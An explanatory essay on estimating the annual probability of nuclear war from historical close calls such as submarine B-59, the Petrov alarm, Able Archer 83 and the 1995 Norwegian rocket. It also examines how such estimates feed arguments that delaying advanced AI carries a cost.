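# Nuclear Close Calls, the Annual Risk of Catastrophe and the Case for Faster AI

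## From close calls to an annual probability

A nuclear close call, or near miss, is an incident that might have led to the use of nuclear weapons in war but did not. Some began with a false warning of attack and others with a crisis between governments, and historians often disagree about how close a given incident came to nuclear use. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so analysts have turned to these incidents to judge how likely nuclear war is. Several have used them to estimate an annual probability, the chance that a nuclear war breaks out within one year.

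Some writers on AI now put such numbers to a further use. They argue that slowing AI down is itself dangerous, because each year of delay leaves humanity exposed to nuclear war for a year longer. Laid out in full, the argument has four links:

1. From the record of close calls one can estimate the annual probability of nuclear war.
2. Some nuclear wars would amount to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. The annual probability of nuclear war therefore gives an annual probability of existential catastrophe.
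3. Advanced AI, and above all superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks), would remove much of this danger.
4. Delay therefore costs lives, or puts the human future at risk.

Nick Bostrom (2026) defends the claims about AI and delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He points out that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and argues that a superintelligence with the right aims could prevent many of these deaths and help governments avoid war. His calculations depend mostly on ordinary mortality, so someone who distrusts every estimate of nuclear risk could still accept his conclusion about people now alive. The nuclear estimate matters more to people who worry about humanity's whole future, which ordinary deaths do not threaten.

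### Deterrence and the minutes before a decision

Nuclear deterrence means discouraging attack by threatening to respond with nuclear weapons. According to Erin Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, US policy is to retaliate against a nuclear strike. The United States declares this to persuade adversaries never to launch one. The threat is credible only if enough weapons, and someone with the authority to fire them, would survive the enemy's first strike. Submarines at sea are hard to find, but an enemy could locate missiles in fixed silos and destroy many of them on the ground.

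Launch on warning is one answer to that weakness. A state fires its missiles once its sensors detect an attack, before the incoming warheads land. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), an American advocacy group, reported that the United States and Russia both kept many hundreds of weapons ready to launch within minutes for this purpose. Both states deliberately leave unclear how firmly they would follow through. Under a Reagan administration directive in the National Security Archive's (2019) collection of declassified papers, the United States would not irrevocably "rely on" launch on warning, but would leave Soviet planners very unsure of how it might respond. A US president may also "ride out" an attack, absorbing the strike and answering later with the forces that survive.

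The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) estimates that the American warning system consists of about 250 ground, space and airborne systems. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, describes how it handles an alarm. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines almost at once. Ground stations process the data and pass it to three command centres, where duty teams judge how confident they are that an attack is under way. If their confidence is high enough, officers bring progressively more senior people into a conference, and finally the president. If the attack looked massive and came by surprise, they would probably go to the president immediately. About ten minutes after launch, ground radars could detect the missiles in mid-flight. Because radar and infrared sensing work on different physical principles, agreement between them is much better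 evidence than either alone, but a president short of time might decide before radar data arrived.

According to the Congressional Research Service, missiles from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines near the coast perhaps half that. Detection, assessment, the briefing and the launch all have to happen in that time, and some analysts think the president would have under ten minutes to decide. Reagan put the figure at six minutes, and wondered in his memoirs how anyone could apply reason at such a moment. American land-based missiles could leave their silos two minutes after the order, and nobody can recall them once launched.

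A false alarm is dangerous because leaders have the same limited time to respond as they would in a real attack. Greg Weaver, a former official on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that one can have very high confidence in a warning but almost never absolute certainty. A leader who believed a false warning and fired back would be starting the war. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018), from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, treats this as one of the two basic ways a nuclear war can begin. In the other, a state strikes first knowing that nobody has attacked it with nuclear weapons, usually during a war or a severe crisis. The two overlap in practice, since people are more likely to believe an alarm when they already expect an attack.

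Analysts disagree about how much danger the short deadline adds. Critics of prompt launch argue that time pressure could cause a war by mistake. Its defenders reply that a president can always wait and would be unlikely to read ambiguous signals as an all-out attack. The danger therefore depends largely on what a particular person would do within a few minutes, in a situation hardly anyone has faced. The same uncertainty affects estimates of the escalation probability, the chance that a given close call would have ended in nuclear war.

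### How an annual probability accumulates

The engineer Martin Hellman insists in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that it makes no sense to speak of "the probability of a nuclear war" without naming a period. An annual probability sets that period at one year. If the chance of war is p in every year, the chance of getting through one year without war is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one war in n years is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 percent, the chance of war over 80 years is about 55 percent, because 0.99⁸⁰ is about 0.45. If p is 0.1 percent, it is about 8 percent.

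| Annual probability | 10 years | 30 years | 80 years | 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 55% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 8% | 18% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 2% |

Even a very rough estimate would be useful. Hellman compares two extremes. He considers a risk of one in 100 million a year acceptable, which is about the chance that an asteroid big enough to cause extinction hits the Earth. At 1 percent a year, a child born today would more likely than not live to see a nuclear war.

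Most of the estimates assume a Poisson process, in which events arrive at a constant average rate of λ per year and events in one period do not affect those in the next. Over t years, the chance of at least one event is 1 − exp(−λt). A rate is an average count, so unlike a probability it can exceed one. For rare events, the annual rate and annual probability are nearly equal. A rate of 0.01 per year gives an annual probability of 0.00995 and, as Baum and colleagues calculate, a 63 percent probability over a century.

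In such a process, the chance of a nuclear war next year doesn't depend on how many years have passed without one. If the rate really is 1 percent a year, it is still 1 percent after seventy years without a nuclear war. If close calls arrive at rate r and each has the same independent chance q of ending in war, wars arrive at rate r × q. To take invented figures, if there were one close call every two years and one in 200 led to war, the rate of war would be 0.5 × 0.005, or 0.25 percent a year. Archives and memoirs give some idea of r but much less of q, because every close call on record ended without a war.

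The real danger is not constant. Hellman thinks the worst month of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis probably held more than 10 percent of all the risk in the 66 years he considers, though it made up only 0.13 percent of the time. He still uses a constant rate because nobody knows when the next such month will come. This does little harm to the arithmetic, since the risk over a long period depends on the total of the yearly rates, and an average gives the same total. A larger assumption is that the average rate over the next eighty years will resemble that of the last eighty, even though the number of nuclear-armed states, their weapons and their disputes have all changed.

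Compounding an average annual rate overstates the long-run risk when the true rate is uncertain. Suppose an analyst thinks 0.1 percent and 1.9 percent a year equally likely. The average is 1 percent, which compounds to a 55 percent chance of war over 80 years. Averaging the two 80-year chances instead gives about 43 percent, because at the higher rate the chance is already near 80 percent and has little room left to grow. People often make this error when they average several experts' annual figures and compound the result.

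### Background risk and transition risk

Background risk, or state risk, is danger that accumulates for as long as the world stays in its present condition. *State vs. step risk*, an encyclopaedia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion board of the effective altruism movement, gives the example of an asteroid impact, which is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029 unless someone can deflect asteroids. Nuclear war is also a state risk as long as countries keep large arsenals on alert.

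Transition risk, or step risk, is the one-off danger of making a change, in this case deploying superintelligent AI. It does not generally grow with the time the change takes, so there is no general presumption for or against postponing it. The entry credits the distinction to Bostrom's earlier book *Superintelligence*. His new paper illustrates both kinds of risk with a patient who has severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient. Without surgery, the chance of dying on any one day is small but keeps adding up, and a better surgeon may or may not become available in the meantime. Bostrom's deployment model tries to work out how long to wait, which depends on how fast the operation becomes safer.

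For someone concerned with people now alive, the annual probability of nuclear war matters because a war could kill them, and a war that killed a billion people would weigh heavily even if civilisation recovered. For someone concerned with humanity's long-term future, the same war matters only to the extent that recovery might fail. If, purely for illustration, one nuclear war in fifty would be an existential catastrophe, an annual probability of 1 percent becomes a background existential risk of 0.02 percent a year. The expected harm from delaying AI falls by the same factor of fifty. Writers who use the 1 percent directly in an argument about human extinction have skipped this step.

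### Learning from a quiet record

Estimates of rare events usually start with a prior, the probability someone assigns before seeing a piece of evidence, and end with a posterior, the probability they assign after seeing it. Suppose a landlord buys an old boiler that is equally likely, as far as the landlord knows, to be either of two makes. The unreliable make breaks down in 20 percent of winters and the reliable make in 2 percent. The prior for the unreliable make is 50 percent. Five winters then pass without a breakdown. The probability of this is about 33 percent (0.8⁵) for an unreliable boiler and about 90 percent (0.98⁵) for a reliable one. The posterior for the unreliable make is therefore 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.90), or about 27 percent, and the chance of a breakdown next winter has fallen from 11 percent to about 7 percent.

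The landlord learns something from quiet winters only because the rate is unknown, since the winters don't change the boiler itself. The result also depends on how confident the landlord was at the start. A landlord who began 90 percent sure that the boiler was the poor make would still be 77 percent sure after the same five winters.

We can use the years without nuclear war since the start of the Cold War in the same way, but we learn little from them. Hellman dates the era of nuclear deterrence from 1955, which makes it about seventy years long. If the true annual probability had been 5 percent, seventy years without a nuclear war would have had only a 3 percent chance, so a rate that high looks unlikely. At 1 percent the chance is 49 percent, and at 0.01 percent it is 99 percent. The record thus favours 0.01 percent over 1 percent by odds of only two to one, although one rate is a hundred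 times the other. These odds also don't account for the fact that a large enough war would have left far fewer people to look back at the record.

The bombings of 1945 don't help much either. One nuclear war in 72 years would suggest an annual rate of 1 in 72, but Baum and colleagues reject that figure, partly because only one country had the bomb at the time and could use it without fear of nuclear retaliation. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a study that Congress required, also concludes that past cases are too rare to give much direct evidence for an empirical estimate.

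This is why close calls are appealing as evidence. *Historical Case Study*, by the political scientist Andrew Bennett, recounts how investigators in airline safety and anaesthesia have reduced the number of disasters by studying near misses, which are far more common. Hellman compares each year of deterrence to a coin toss in which tails means no nuclear war. Every toss so far has come up tails, but in 1962 the coin teetered on its edge, which is also evidence about the risk.

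His example from engineering is Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had its first fatal crash in July 2000. A tyre burst on runway debris and ruptured a fuel tank, and the fuel caught fire. Well before then, Concorde's tyres had been failing between ten and a hundred times as often as those of the subsonic fleet, and more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a tank. An analyst who followed these partial failures, and not only crashes, might well have grounded the aircraft.

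For the fire and the crash, the analyst could have used data from other aircraft, but nuclear deterrence has no closely comparable cases. Hellman suggests using war games and failures of non-nuclear deterrence, such as the outbreak of the First World War, but these are much looser substitutes. Governments also have strong reasons to hide their near misses, so the public list is certainly incomplete. Bennett favours studying the cases closely but doubts that they will yield clear point estimates of the risk, and thinks they may do more to show which paths to nuclear use deserve attention.

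## The lists of close calls and how close they came

Any estimated rate of nuclear close calls depends on what counts as a close call, and the three best-known lists use different criteria. The shortest has 13 entries and the longest has 60.

### Three lists

Alan Phillips, a campaigner for the abolition of nuclear weapons, compiled a list of twenty mishaps that the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation published in 1998. He feared that one side would receive a false alarm and raise the readiness of its forces while it checked. The other side would notice and raise its own readiness, which the first would take as confirmation. Phillips looked for incidents that could have started such a chain of events, relying mainly on *The Limits of Safety*, a 1993 study of American nuclear forces by the political scientist Scott Sagan. On one night of the Suez crisis in 1956, for example, American headquarters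 in Europe received reports that unidentified aircraft were flying over Turkey, that a hundred Soviet fighters were over Syria, that a British bomber had been shot down there and that the Russian fleet was moving through the Dardanelles. The aircraft over Turkey were swans, and the other reports also had innocent explanations.

Almost all of Phillips's mishaps happened on the American side, and eleven of the twenty happened during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 or in the weeks before it. He concedes that nobody can tell how dangerous each one was, but calculates that if each had one chance in 100 of ending in disaster, the chance of surviving all twenty would be 0.99²⁰, or 82 percent, about the same as surviving one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette. The one in 100 is only an illustration, and multiplying the odds this way assumes that the incidents were independent.

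Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014), in *Too Close for Comfort*, a report for the London foreign-affairs institute Chatham House, were more selective. They counted only cases in which people contemplated using nuclear weapons and nearly did so through misjudgement or misperception, and found 13 between 1962 and 2002. They left out weapon accidents and losses of nuclear material. They also left out the Berlin crisis of 1961, because in their view the governments escalated deliberately, and the siege of Dien Bien Phu in 1954, when the United States may have considered giving nuclear weapons to the French. Because they chose cases to study how human judgement had prevented nuclear use, it is unsurprising that their conclusions give it so much importance.

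The largest list is the one that Baum and colleagues compiled to go with their model of how nuclear wars begin. It has 60 incidents, one of which is the Second World War itself, sorted under 14 scenarios. Grouping the scenarios gives this picture:

| How a nuclear war might have begun | Scenarios | Incidents | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate escalation in a war or crisis | 3 | 29 | Korean War, 1950–51; Berlin, 1961; Kargil, 1999 |
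| Escalation that no government intended | 3 | 5 | Submarine B-59, 1962 |
| Detonation by rogue officers or terrorists | 2 | 8 | Soviet coup attempt, 1991 |
| Accidental detonation | 2 | 3 | Bombs dropped near Goldsboro, North Carolina, 1961 |
| False alarm | 4 | 15 | Petrov alarm, 1983; Norwegian rocket, 1995 |

Two of the 14 scenarios have no incidents. Baum and colleagues found no case of unintended escalation in a proxy war, where nuclear-armed states back other belligerents, and no case in which a state's weapon came close to exploding by accident on foreign soil.

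They did not give a probability of nuclear war, although they insist that one can be worked out in principle. To get from a list to a probability, an analyst has to say how close each incident came, which they regard as a matter of subtle historical interpretation on which experts disagree. Any figure they offered would have involved a great deal of guesswork. In their model, each state has an inclination to use nuclear weapons, which rises and falls with events, and a threshold at which it would act. War begins when the inclination crosses the threshold, so a close call is a moment when the gap between them was narrow. That gap is hard to judge because historians cannot measure either quantity, and both vary from one leader or officer to another.

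Newer lists are mostly timelines for general readers. Chatham House published the twelve-item *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (2016), and Conn's *Accidental Nuclear War* (2016) is an illustrated timeline for the Future of Life Institute, an American group concerned with catastrophic risks. The most recent is Wikipedia's running list. It counts anything that could have set off even a single nuclear weapon, so a bomb that nearly exploded in a plane crash qualifies even if nobody would have mistaken it for an attack. Kris Yotam's wiki has a copy of the list from March 2026. The 2018 dataset is still the most systematic of these lists, but it ends before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

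### What the lists miss and what they mix

Governments classify records to protect military secrets and sometimes to avoid embarrassment, and the people responsible for an error rarely volunteer details. Lewis and colleagues warn that their 13 cases might be a complete list or only the tip of an iceberg, and that decades could pass before anyone knows. Sagan used the same image for the incidents he found in American archives. Records don't always become public with time. The United States set up a National Declassification Center in 2009, yet Lewis and colleagues still found excessive secrecy there, with agencies competing and sometimes reclassifying what others had released.

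The states that release the most information about their close calls look the most accident-prone. In Baum and colleagues' dataset, ten of the 15 false alarms arose on the American side, four on the Soviet or Russian side and one in France. None comes from China, India, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea or Britain alone. A reader of *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down*, a post on the EA Forum, noticed the same pattern in a list of ten close calls, six of them mainly American. The United States and Russia have had by far the most weapons and the most elaborate warning systems, so they have probably had the most false alarms. It would still be strange if the seven other nuclear-armed states had had only one between them.

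China is the clearest gap in the lists. Lewis and colleagues found no reported Chinese close call, but they mention that Mao's deputy Lin Biao put the armed forces, including the young nuclear force, on alert during a confrontation with the Soviet Union in 1969. The official Chinese account, which many historians doubt, is that Lin acted without authority. There are memoirs and interviews about Soviet close calls but few internal documents. General Valery Yarynich, who had worked on Soviet nuclear command, described frequent false alarms in the Soviet warning system, hardly any of which appear on a public list.

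The compilers agree that public sources probably understate the number of close calls. Bennett suggests that a better list would therefore help to set a lower bound on nuclear risk. This argument holds for the number of incidents but is weaker for the danger they posed, because some entries may be exaggerated or may never have happened. John Bordne, a former American missile operator on Okinawa, said that his crew received an order to launch 32 missiles during the Cuban crisis and held back because the alert level didn't match the order. Baum and colleagues include the episode but note that others dispute it.

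Some of their other entries could hardly have led to war. One is the Islamic State's attempt in 2014 to buy "red mercury", a nuclear material that does not exist. Another is a 1990 study of nuclear options against the Iraqi army, which the US defence secretary, Dick Cheney, said he had ordered out of curiosity. A third is President Truman's claim to have threatened the Soviet Union over Iran in 1946, for which researchers have found no evidence. Such entries are useful for thinking about how a war might start, but it would make little sense to count them alongside a live missile warning and multiply the total by a single escalation probability.

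Even within one category, the cases differ. According to *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), scholars tend to treat "nuclear crises" as events with a shared logic but disagree about what that logic is. Some think nuclear weapons make leaders more cautious at every stage of a dispute, so a crisis between nuclear powers is less dangerous than it looks. An analyst who agrees would give the 29 cases of deliberate escalation a much lower probability than one who thinks crises easily slip out of control.

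The incidents also depend on each other. Baum and colleagues list the Cuban missile crisis, four incidents within it, and a false warning days later as separate entries. On 3 June 1980 a faulty computer chip made American warning displays show missiles that didn't exist, and three days later the same chip did it again. Phillips's eleven Cuban entries all depended on the same few leaders, at a time when the same forces were on alert. If those eleven were a single test of the leaders' restraint, his calculation would have ten trials, and the chance of survival would rise from 82 to 90 percent. But a crisis can make each accident more dangerous than it would be in calm times, so treating all eleven as one event with a one in 100 chance of catastrophe may understate the risk.

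### Submarine B-59 and the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba and began a naval blockade of the island. The Soviet Union had sent four submarines towards Cuba, each with nuclear torpedoes aboard. Lewis and colleagues say each submarine carried three 15-kiloton torpedoes, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, while Baum and colleagues mention only one torpedo on the submarine B-59. The American navy dropped small practice depth charges to force the submarines to the surface. Washington had told Moscow it would do this, but nobody told the submarine commanders.

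By 27 October B-59 had been out of contact with Moscow for about two days. As the charges exploded around the boat, its captain, Valentin Savitsky, did not know whether war had begun. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, later recalled him shouting, "We will die, but we will sink them all". By some accounts Savitsky ordered the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, another senior officer, talked him out of it, and B-59 surfaced late that night or early the next morning, depending on the account. In the best-known version, three officers had to agree to fire the torpedo. Savitsky and the political officer were in favour, and Arkhipov refused.

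Other evidence makes the story less dramatic. Orlov also credited the deputy political officer with helping to calm Savitsky, which contradicts the version in which Arkhipov acted alone. Baum and colleagues found that sources conflict on whether the crew could have fired without orders from Moscow. According to the historian Svetlana Savranskaya, who collected the submariners' testimony, the boat's communications officer remembered Arkhipov's calming influence but said they had never been close to a deliberate launch. He thought an accident or equipment failure was the greater danger.

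Both versions rest on what crew members remembered decades later. Even an order to prepare the torpedo would be weak evidence of an intention to fire it. On another of the four submarines, B-130, Captain Nikolai Shumkov gave a similar order mainly so that the political officer could not report him as reluctant to fight. The episode does show that frightened men had control of a nuclear weapon when they couldn't reach their government and had misunderstood what the Americans were doing. It doesn't show whether the chance that they would use it was one in three or one in several hundred. Phillips's 1998 list omits B-59 because the story became widely known only in 2002.

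On the same day, an American U-2 spy plane strayed over Siberia during a flight near the North Pole to collect traces of Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights had prevented its pilot, Charles Maultsby, from navigating by the stars. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and two American fighters took off to escort him home. Because of the alert, the American fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, which either pilot was physically able to fire on his own. Maultsby ran out of fuel and glided back to Alaska. Soviet commanders had not mistaken his plane for a bomber, though Khrushchev later wrote to Kennedy that it "could be easily taken for a nuclear bomber".

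People who managed the crisis also disagreed about the overall danger. *The Danger of False Peril* (Stigler 2016) reports that Kennedy put the odds of a Soviet-American war at "between one in three and even". McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later wrote that the risk of nuclear war had been small, "given the prudence and unchallenged final control of the two leaders". Writers usually give Bundy's estimate as one in 100, which would make Kennedy's 33 to 50 times as high.

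Kennedy was estimating the chance of war and Bundy the chance of nuclear war, which may explain part of the gap, since an American invasion of Cuba could have led to fighting that stayed conventional. It would explain the whole gap only if a war between the superpowers had a 2 or 3 percent chance of becoming nuclear, which seems low for a war over nuclear missiles. More likely, they also disagreed about how far Kennedy and Khrushchev would have gone before backing down. Kennedy's figure also reflects how the odds looked to him during the crisis, when he could not know Khrushchev's intentions. Bundy judged the risk knowing how the crisis had ended, and hindsight can make a crisis look safer than it was.

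Phillips quotes Bundy but disagrees with him. He says that American commanders in Europe raised the alert at some bases after NATO's supreme commander had decided against it, and that Britain's Bomber Command went to a higher state of readiness without the authority of the prime minister or the defence minister. If so, the leaders had less control than Bundy thought. But the British example is disputed. Lewis and colleagues report that the head of Bomber Command was entitled to declare that level of alert himself, and they found no sign that he acted against ministers' wishes. They also cite frontline crews who remember sitting in their cockpits at five minutes' readiness on the afternoon of 27 October. That is a higher state than the official record shows, and nobody has explained the discrepancy.

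### The Petrov alarm, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow received satellite reports that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had instructions to pass such a warning up the chain of command at once. According to Lewis and colleagues, the leadership would have had eight to ten minutes to retaliate.

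Petrov doubted the warning because an American first strike would surely have involved far more than five missiles, and because the system could not make out the missiles' trails. Lewis and colleagues say that he reported the warning to his superiors as false, but Baum and colleagues write that he declined to report it. He then waited 15 to 20 minutes to find out whether he was right. The satellite had picked up sunlight reflected off clouds.

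Petrov is popularly credited with saving the world. *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), from the Moscow research institute PIR Center, traces the story's popularity in the Western press to 1993. If Petrov had reported the warning as genuine, a Soviet launch would still have required officers above him to believe in an attack by five missiles without seeing them on radar. The country's leader, Yuri Andropov, would have had to believe it too, and order a launch before any warhead landed. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that someone higher up might have reached the same conclusion as Petrov. Frequent false alarms would also have given Soviet officers some practice in doubting their satellites.

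Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, points out on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022) that the Petrov story assumes a Soviet policy of launching on warning. In his account, the Soviet Union built its forces mainly to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever missiles and submarines survived, a posture that Soviet planners called "deep second strike". A leadership with that plan could have waited for the missiles to land, and a false alarm would then have ended by itself within half an hour. Podvig adds that the full story is more complicated and that, as far as he knows, Petrov never claimed to have saved the world.

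This is a strong objection because it removes the step that makes a false alarm most dangerous. But a leader might not have followed the planned posture that night. Andropov was seriously ill, relations with Washington were the worst in years, and a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard weeks earlier. Most of the evidence suggests that the chance of war was far lower than the popular story implies, though probably not zero. Petrov's scepticism may have spared a few of his superiors a much harder decision.

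### Able Archer 83

Six weeks later, from 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staff rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise code-named Able Archer 83. They imagined a war in Europe that NATO was losing, and went through every stage of alert up to a simulated nuclear attack. No one planned to move real weapons into position. The danger was that Soviet leaders might think the exercise was cover for a real attack and strike first.

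Soviet leaders had some reason to fear that Able Archer was cover for a real attack. Soviet intelligence was running Operation RYAN, a worldwide effort to detect preparations for a Western first strike, and one scenario it considered was an attack that began as an exercise. The United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Able Archer also used a new message format and new weapons release procedures, and it followed a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American troops to Europe. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, was uneasy enough about the plan that the White House dropped Reagan from the exercise.

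Lewis and colleagues list signs that the exercise alarmed the Soviets. Moscow told its intelligence office in London to watch for alerts at Western bases, and cables to that office on 8 and 9 November wrongly reported that American bases had gone on alert. Soviet air forces in Eastern Europe raised their readiness, some long-range missiles went to combat readiness, and 75 mobile missile launchers moved to prepared sites. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London secretly working for Britain, passed on warnings about Soviet fears, and a former chief historian of the CIA credited him with keeping matters from getting out of hand. British defence intelligence staff wrote in 1984 that the Russians appeared to have reacted to the exercise in an unprecedented way.

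Soviet officers remembered things differently. General Andrian Danilevich of the General Staff said there was never a "war scare" at its headquarters and nobody there believed an attack was imminent. General Ivan Yesin recalled that his colleagues knew NATO was holding an exercise but could not completely rule out a strike. The Soviet movements may have been routine. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, reportedly went to his wartime bunker on 2 November, five days before the exercise began. Rainer Rupp, East Germany's spy inside NATO, reported on 9 November that Able Archer was not cover for an attack.

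A 1984 intelligence estimate also concluded that Soviet leaders had not perceived a genuine danger of imminent war. Sceptics point out that Western governments had a motive to play the episode down, since they were trying to persuade their publics to accept the new missiles. The State Department did ask for a toned-down version of the estimate to show to allies.

Moscow has released no documents on how the Politburo or the General Staff reacted, so historians rely on cables, Western intelligence and retired officers' memories. Some think Soviet intelligence analysts left alarming details out of their reports to the leadership, while others think the leaders' fears made analysts keep looking for confirmation. There is fairly good evidence that the Soviets were anxious, but much less that anyone in Moscow considered a pre-emptive strike that week, and it seems more likely that no one did. The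 misunderstanding could have been much more dangerous if a real crisis had happened at the same time.

### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995 scientists in Norway launched a large research rocket to study the northern lights. To Russian radar operators it looked much like a Trident missile from an American submarine, which could have blinded Russia's radars by exploding high in the atmosphere before a larger attack. Norway had written to neighbouring countries, including Russia, the month before with the launch site and a range of possible dates, but the letter never reached the radar crews.

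Within minutes, officers brought President Boris Yeltsin one of the briefcases that Russian leaders use to authorise a launch. He spoke by telephone with General Mikhail Kolesnikov, the chief of the General Staff, until it was clear that the rocket would land outside Russia. Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated the briefcase. Baum and colleagues decline to rate how close the incidents came, but they write in passing that this one "nearly saw Russia launch nuclear weapons".

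Phillips added the rocket to his list as a postscript and called the claim that it nearly caused a war debatable. By his account, the radars established within five minutes that the rocket would miss Russia. Lewis and colleagues accept that the warning system worked properly and that the problem was mistaken identity. Seen this way, the episode was a successful test of the system. Radar detected an unknown rocket, the president was on the phone in time, satellites showed no further launches, and he waited.

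Waiting was easier than it would have been in 1962 or 1983 because the Cold War was over, no dispute was pushing Russia towards conflict with the United States, and a nuclear war was unlikely to begin with a single missile. The briefcase shows that the alarm reached Yeltsin, while neither the Petrov alarm nor the American false alarm of November 1979 reached a national leader. It reveals little about how inclined he was to launch, and no public evidence suggests that he wanted to. The same radar picture could have been far more convincing during a war between Russia and NATO.

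### Luck or prudence

Lewis and colleagues conclude from their cases that the world has been lucky. They think inadvertent nuclear use was more likely than most people believed, and that individuals often prevented it by ignoring procedure. They ask how long the world can count on this, and whether people in every nuclear-armed state would do the same.

Tertrais (2017), in *"On the Brink"—Really?*, examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded that nuclear war was not avoided by luck. He argues that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons have been responsible, prudent and careful, and that the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". The historian Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, is also sceptical of most close calls, but makes an exception for the Cuban missile crisis, which he describes as arguably the last real threat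 of thermonuclear war.

Both sides accept that the alarms and misunderstandings happened and that the people involved held back, but they disagree about how reliably others in the same position would have done so. Petrov's decision to distrust a warning of five missiles was an example of a sound system at work if almost any trained officer would have made it, but luck if a less sceptical colleague might easily have been on duty. He was covering another officer's shift that night, which supports the view that it was luck, but nobody knows what that officer would have done.

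Disobedience is weaker evidence of danger than it seems, because following the rules might also have ended safely. The Chatham House cases include something close to a controlled comparison. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for Britain and the United States, had a telephone signal to warn of an imminent Soviet attack. In November 1962, after his arrest, British and American intelligence both received the signal. Gervase Cowell, the British intelligence chief in Moscow, guessed correctly that Penkovsky's captors were behind it and broke his instructions by not telling London. The CIA officer who received it followed procedure and passed it on. His superiors made further checks, the Soviet authorities caught and expelled an American diplomat, and nothing worse happened.

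A different weakness of Tertrais's reading is that leaders and officers who trust their own prudence may stop looking for the cases in which it nearly failed. Benoît Pelopidas, one of Lewis's co-authors, argues in *The unbearable lightness of luck* that overconfidence in people's ability to control nuclear crises is itself dangerous, and he criticises scholars and officials for failing to learn from the Cuban crisis. A long run of careful behaviour is evidence that such behaviour is common, but it is weaker evidence of how people would act in rarer combinations of events, such as a convincing false alarm in the middle of a war, because the record contains so few of them.

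The record of restraint also comes mostly from two countries. The best-documented false alarms involved American, Soviet or Russian officers, many of whom had years of experience with unreliable warning systems. Nawaz Sharif, Pakistan's prime minister during the 1999 Kargil conflict, said he learned from President Clinton during the conflict that his own army had been moving nuclear warheads. General Pervez Musharraf, who then commanded that army, later wrote that Pakistan's nuclear delivery system was not operational at the time.

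## Estimates built from chains of events

The disputes over submarine B-59 and the Petrov alarm show how hard it is to give a whole incident a single probability. An analyst can make this easier by splitting the path to nuclear war into steps, estimating the chance of each and multiplying. Some early steps, such as false alarms, have happened often enough to count, so only the later ones need guesswork. Engineers call this probabilistic risk assessment and use it for systems such as nuclear reactors, where complete failures are very rare. Two attempts to apply it to nuclear war, one starting from political crises and the other from false alarms, both produced estimates of about 1 percent a year.

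### Hellman's four steps

Hellman found no published estimate of how often nuclear deterrence might fail, so in 2008 he made a rough one on his own. To keep the problem small, he considered only one way a war could start, a crisis over Cuba. He explains the calculation in Stanford University's *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a handout for his students.

| Step | Hellman's input | Running result, per year |
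|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could set off a Cuban crisis | 3 times in 50 years | 6% |
| It turns into a major crisis | 1 in 3 | 2% |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon during the crisis | 10–50% | 0.2–1% |
| Nuclear use grows into full-scale war | 10–50% | 0.02–0.5% |

One of the three events was the American deployment of missiles in Turkey from 1961, which helped cause the 1962 crisis. Another was President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, to stop arms reaching rebels in El Salvador. A new blockade would have broken one of the concessions that ended the 1962 crisis. The third was the American plan for missile defences in eastern Europe, which Hellman thinks came close to provoking a new crisis.

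The choice of events matters less than it seems. Three events in 50 years, one of which led to a crisis, amount to one crisis in 50 years, or 2 percent a year. If Hellman had found six events and still one crisis, the rate of events would have doubled, the share leading to a crisis would have halved, and the product would still be 2 percent. He later merged the two steps, reasoning that fewer inputs leave less room for error and unconscious bias.

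That leaves a rate based on one crisis. Hellman allows that one could also argue for 1 or 4 percent a year, but the usual 95 percent confidence interval for one event in 50 years is much wider, from about 0.05 to 11 percent a year.

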